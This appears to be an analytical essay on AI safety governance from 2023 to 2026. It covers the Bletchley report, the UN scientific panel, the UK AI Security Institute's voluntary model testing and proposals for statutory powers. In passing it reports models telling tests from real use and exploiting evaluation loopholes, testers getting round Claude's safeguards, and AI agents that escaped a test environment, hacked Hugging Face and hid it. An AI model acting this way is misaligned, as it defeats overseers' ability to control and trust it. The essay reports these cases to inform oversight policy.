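The reports also let readers check what people said at the Bletchley roundtables. François-Philippe Champagne's group thought the models of the day made attacks "slightly easier". Bengio reported much the same in May 2024. He found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cyber tasks, and no clear evidence that it helped people obtain pathogens more than the internet did.

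For cyberattacks, "slightly" is now out of date. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had evidence from AI companies that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI in real operations. In tests, leading models' success rate at reproducing known software vulnerabilities with a working attack on a single attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30% during 2025. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict two models over their cyber capabilities, and then in 2026 asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model.

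The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice build a weapon, but this does not show that they would. Models can now troubleshoot virology protocols at expert level, which is a reason to worry, but building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practice.

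Yi Zeng's group expected frontier models to keep surprising their creators, and this judgement has held up best. o3 did well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. In 2026 his team still considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would stall, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. A range that wide means that experts are still bad at forecasting. Dangerous abilities may also become harder to catch before release, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

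Josephine Teo's group considered the models of 2023 "relatively easily controlled". In May 2024 there was still broad consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape control. In its first thematic brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found no assurance that people can reliably control today's AI agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

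Teo's group was probably right about 2023. But its reassurance depended on the limits of that year's models, and developers have been working to remove those limits by building agents. Quoting the 2023 phrase as a description of current AI therefore misuses it.

### Criticisms of the report

In February 2024, the blogger Stephen Arnold, an early critic, complained in *An International AI Panel* (Arnold, 2024) that the panel had no members from the American technology giants, that academics and political "professionals" dominated it, and that AI would spread faster than a panel could write about it.

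The first complaint is weak. Companies that sell the models have an obvious interest in how a report describes their risks, and the writers can get technical information by asking companies to review drafts, as they did from the first full report onwards. Industry also had a place on the panel, since Japan nominated Sony's chief technology officer. But Arnold was right about speed, and twenty months later Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded the point in the title of their article.

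Another objection is that not all the sources are peer-reviewed, and some of the most important information about attacks and dangerous capabilities comes from the developers. In the interim report, Bengio answered that the field moves too quickly to wait for journals, and set out criteria for a good source, such as describing its methods clearly and discussing objections in good faith. These criteria are much more useful for judging a published paper than a company's account of its own internal tests, which outsiders often cannot repeat.

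The ban on recommendations also has a drawback. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, and governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The ban prevents the scientists from advising on this choice, though they can describe it. They defend the ban by arguing that policy involves value judgements about how much caution to exercise, which elected governments should make. It's also doubtful that China and 28 other countries would have kept nominating experts to a body that told them what to do.

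The panel's narrow membership is the hardest criticism for people within the project to answer. Only countries that the UK invited to Bletchley nominated members, so most countries had no part in choosing them.

### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI that most of the world helped to choose. In 2023 the UK intended the State of the Science report to inform the UN's advisory body on AI. According to Minkara of the UN's Washington information centre, that body later recommended creating a scientific panel. Countries agreed to the idea in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, and the General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution on 26 August 2025. It appointed 40 members to three-year terms starting on 12 February 2026. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel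 Peace Prize laureate.

The UN panel has a broader mandate than the Bletchley report. It assesses the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, and provides evidence for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 UN member states. It publishes an annual report, as well as briefs on urgent subjects. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. It covers seven areas, including agriculture, human rights and child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

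Governments nominate representatives to advise Bengio on the Bletchley report, while members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity and write their findings without UN review or approval. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists members from Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Ethiopia, countries that did not attend the Bletchley summit. It also lists two members from the United States, so American scientists take part in both projects, although their government no longer backs the Bletchley report.

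### Whether to keep both

The argument for keeping both reports is that they can divide the work. A 40-person body that answers to the whole world has to cover farming and schools as well as cyberattacks, so it cannot study everything in depth. Bengio's writers can spend 220 pages on emerging risks and safeguards. Keeping both also gives some protection if one loses its funding or political support, which the American withdrawal showed could happen.

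Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states for political legitimacy and a committee of technical experts for scientific rigour. The General Assembly created only one panel, made up of individual experts. The Bletchley report, with its specialist writers and government advisers, is closer to the Oxford design, but with far fewer countries.

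One argument against keeping both is that they already overlap a great deal. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, is also the UN's representative on the Bletchley panel. The preliminary UN report describes almost the same evidence dilemma as the Bletchley report did five months earlier. The UN panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, the sort of emerging risk that Bengio's team had kept for itself when it handed over the broader subjects. Many researchers could end up reviewing the same papers twice, and a government that dislikes one report could quote the other.

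The case for having both is fairly good as long as the Bletchley report offers more technical depth and more frequent updates than the UN panel can. It weakens with every month that the UN panel publishes and the Bletchley team does not. Even if the two merged, governments would still need another source of advice on some of the most dangerous uses of AI, because the UN panel's mandate excludes military AI and the interim Bletchley report left autonomous weapons to other forums.

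## What became of the testing plan and the deferred policies, 2023 to 2026

For most of the three years after Bletchley, British officials tested important new AI models before release, but they relied on developers to give them access voluntarily. By December 2026 the UK still had no law requiring a frontier developer to share a model. The later summits took up only some of the policies the Chair's Summary had deferred to them.

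### What the testing statement left open

The Chair's Summary describes state-led testing more firmly than the testing statement does, where governments only plan to build their ability to test. Companies acknowledged a responsibility to test their own products, but none promised to give a government access to an unreleased model. The UK government included no deadline for sharing one and no penalty for refusing.

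The testing statement also gave the leading role to the country where a model is developed. Governments recognised an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place for models "developed within their countries", and planned to share the results with countries where the models would be released, if they could do so safely. Eight of the nine companies in the session were American, so on a plain reading the United States would make sure that most frontier models were tested and might share the results with the UK. The UK wanted to test the models itself. The statement left room for this by preserving each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens, but it didn't give the UK a right to test them.

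### From the first complaint to published tests

The UK launched AISI on 2 November 2023 as its contribution to the testing plan. The institute's first task was to prepare an evaluation process for the models of 2024.

In spring 2024, Politico reported that AISI had been unable to get access to some companies' unreleased models. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee discussed this in a report of 28 May, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024) noted was addressed to whoever was in government after the coming general election. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* quotes the committee's concern at "suggestions" that AISI lacked access, which "if true" would undermine its mission. The MPs asked the government to list the models AISI had tested and to name any developer that had refused access.

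The MPs considered that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. Withholding a model went against the agreement as the UK described it in the Chair's Summary, but it did not break any promise in the testing statement.

Access became more formal in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with AISI's American counterpart, which worked closely with the British institute. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December. They looked at what the models could do in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also found that they could routinely get round Claude's safeguards.

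These were real government tests, which did not exist before Bletchley. But both reports came out after the models went on sale, and neither institute said whether the company should have released its model.

In February 2025 the British government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on crime and national security rather than bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued testing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion article by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), credits AISI for finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release, and for evaluation software that other countries' institutes now use. The article also points out that AISI depends on the companies' goodwill, because it has no legal power to make them share anything.

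### The American request of September 2026

On 9 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. Anthropic had announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

The likely reason emerged two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

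British ministers could hardly call the request a breach of the testing statement, which does not set an order in which governments should test and gives the home government the leading role. But the request conflicted with the UK's work since 2023 to build an institute whose main value was early access to models.

The White House reportedly reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who also rely on the Telegraph, count 17 days from Politico's story until access returned. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, so the interruption lasted more than a month for that model.

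### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

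This contrasts sharply with the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control, where participants were reassured by how little the models of 2023 could do without human prompting. It also limits the value of testing, because an institute can measure what a model can do, but if nobody has a reliable method for controlling a more powerful one, a test can only show that there is a problem.

Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he said even people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed. He proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI used for good. The independent experts doing the checks might work inside the companies.

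Burnham did not propose to require any of this by law. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the government "asked" companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government plans to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. The latest Budget put another £500 million towards a package that includes testing frontier AI and defending public services against cyberattacks.

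### Whether the later summits took up the deferred policies

The UK had written that participants would return to its eight more ambitious policies at the summits in South Korea and France. They partly did so in Seoul but largely did not in Paris.

At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks at every stage of a model's life, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. This is the nearest any summit has come to the "gates" of the Chair's Summary. The crucial difference is that each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has met it. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would need other regulatory measures alongside them. Governments at Seoul also agreed to work on shared thresholds in time for the next summit. The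 ten countries that had backed the testing statement with the EU joined it again in agreeing to form a network of safety institutes, so the testing plan continued among the same group.

The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds. The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and moved its focus to investment, jobs and public benefit. Its most concrete outcome was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that started with $400 million. About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the UK refused. The UK complained that the text didn't deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. The complaint was fair, but refusing to sign was an odd position for the government that had promised at Bletchley to "act to progress the conclusions".

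India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It focused on spreading AI to poorer countries and produced a voluntary charter on wider access to AI resources. The charter addresses the eighth policy on the 2023 list, sharing the benefits of AI, but does not advance the policies on restraining developers. Switzerland is due to host the following summit in Geneva in 2027.

### Where four of the policies stand

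*Guardrails for growth*, a cross-party report of 18 November 2026 by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the most detailed British account of what is missing from the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The MPs identified ten gaps, several of which closely match policies that participants discussed at Bletchley three years earlier.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is a useful comparison because it already binds the companies concerned. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries this risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand access to a model,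 have it withdrawn from the market, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Policy discussed in 2023 | Gap identified by MPs in 2026 | UK, December 2026 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal footing for voluntary commitments | No statutory power to get access to models | No frontier AI law | Binding duties on the largest models |
| Proof of safety before release | No safety evidence required before release; no power to halt deployment | No requirement | Developers must assess risks, but need no approval |
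| Government testing during training | Weak controls on training and internal use | No right to test | Developers must notify the Commission of very large models; no routine government tests |
| Limits on open-weight release | Weak safeguards for irreversible release | No limits | Same safety duties as other very large models; no ban |

The British government has come closest to creating the legal footing. In February 2024 Rishi Sunak's government said it would consider binding requirements for the most powerful systems, and that summer the Labour Party's manifesto promised binding regulation. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, found that Labour had introduced no such law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly about illegal AI-generated content, but they hadn't used them.

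Nobody has adopted the strong form of proof of safety in the Chair's Summary, which presumes that models are dangerous until proven safe. Even under the EU's law, developers assess their own models and can release them without permission. The Commission has real power to intervene afterwards, but who bears the burden when safety is uncertain has changed little since 2023.

Testing during training looks much more important than it did at Bletchley. In July 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation at OpenAI. They hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data, and tried to hide what they had done. A check just before release would have come too late because the harm happened during testing. The MPs' call for controls on training, internal use and containment directly addresses this case.

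Open-weight models are the hardest of the four for the UK to deal with. The MPs noted that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, which are cheap and easy to adopt. British law could penalise a British company for releasing one, but most of the relevant companies are in China or the United States. The EU has a similar problem, since an order to withdraw a model would not remove copies already downloaded. Burnham said developers should keep models in the hands of good actors and away from bad ones. That is hard to reconcile with open release, but he announced no restriction on it.

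### Voluntary cooperation or statutory powers

The best argument for voluntary cooperation is that it has let AISI test models from the leading American companies without any power to compel them. Cooperative developers can also give testers things that might be hard to require by law, such as a version of the model without its safeguards or time with the engineers who built it. A company forced to share a model may share as little as it can.

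Ministers also worry about losing access to the newest models. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds argued in early December 2026 that getting rid of AI's risks was "not as easy" as passing a law (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also told the BBC that a law could cut Britain off from those models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). The UK is a much smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by staying out of the UK.

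The events of September 2026 support Reynolds more than they first appear to. A UK law requiring developers to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain would not yet have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations. A law covering models on sale anywhere would have forced Anthropic to choose between Parliament and the White House, and it would probably have chosen the White House.

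The MPs' case for statutory powers doesn't depend on that episode. They argued that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models or disclosure of incidents, or settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. In their view, the government, answering to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. They called for several kinds of legislation and an international convention, not a single British law, so Reynolds was rejecting a simpler proposal than theirs.

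Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face incident (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain.

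In her letter, Onwurah also said that Matt Clifford had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford had helped to arrange the Bletchley summit and had defended the testing plan to MPs. Onwurah's complaint was about ARIA, not AISI, but such ties need special care in a testing system without legal duties, because informal arrangements rely on trust among a fairly small group of people.

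The two sides disagree most on whether the government should be able to block a release. Reynolds's fear of losing access is a reasonable objection to that power, but a much weaker one to compulsory incident reporting. The EU already requires reports of serious incidents, and Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. A similar British duty would add little to the companies' existing obligations, and Burnham has made rapid reporting one of his four principles.
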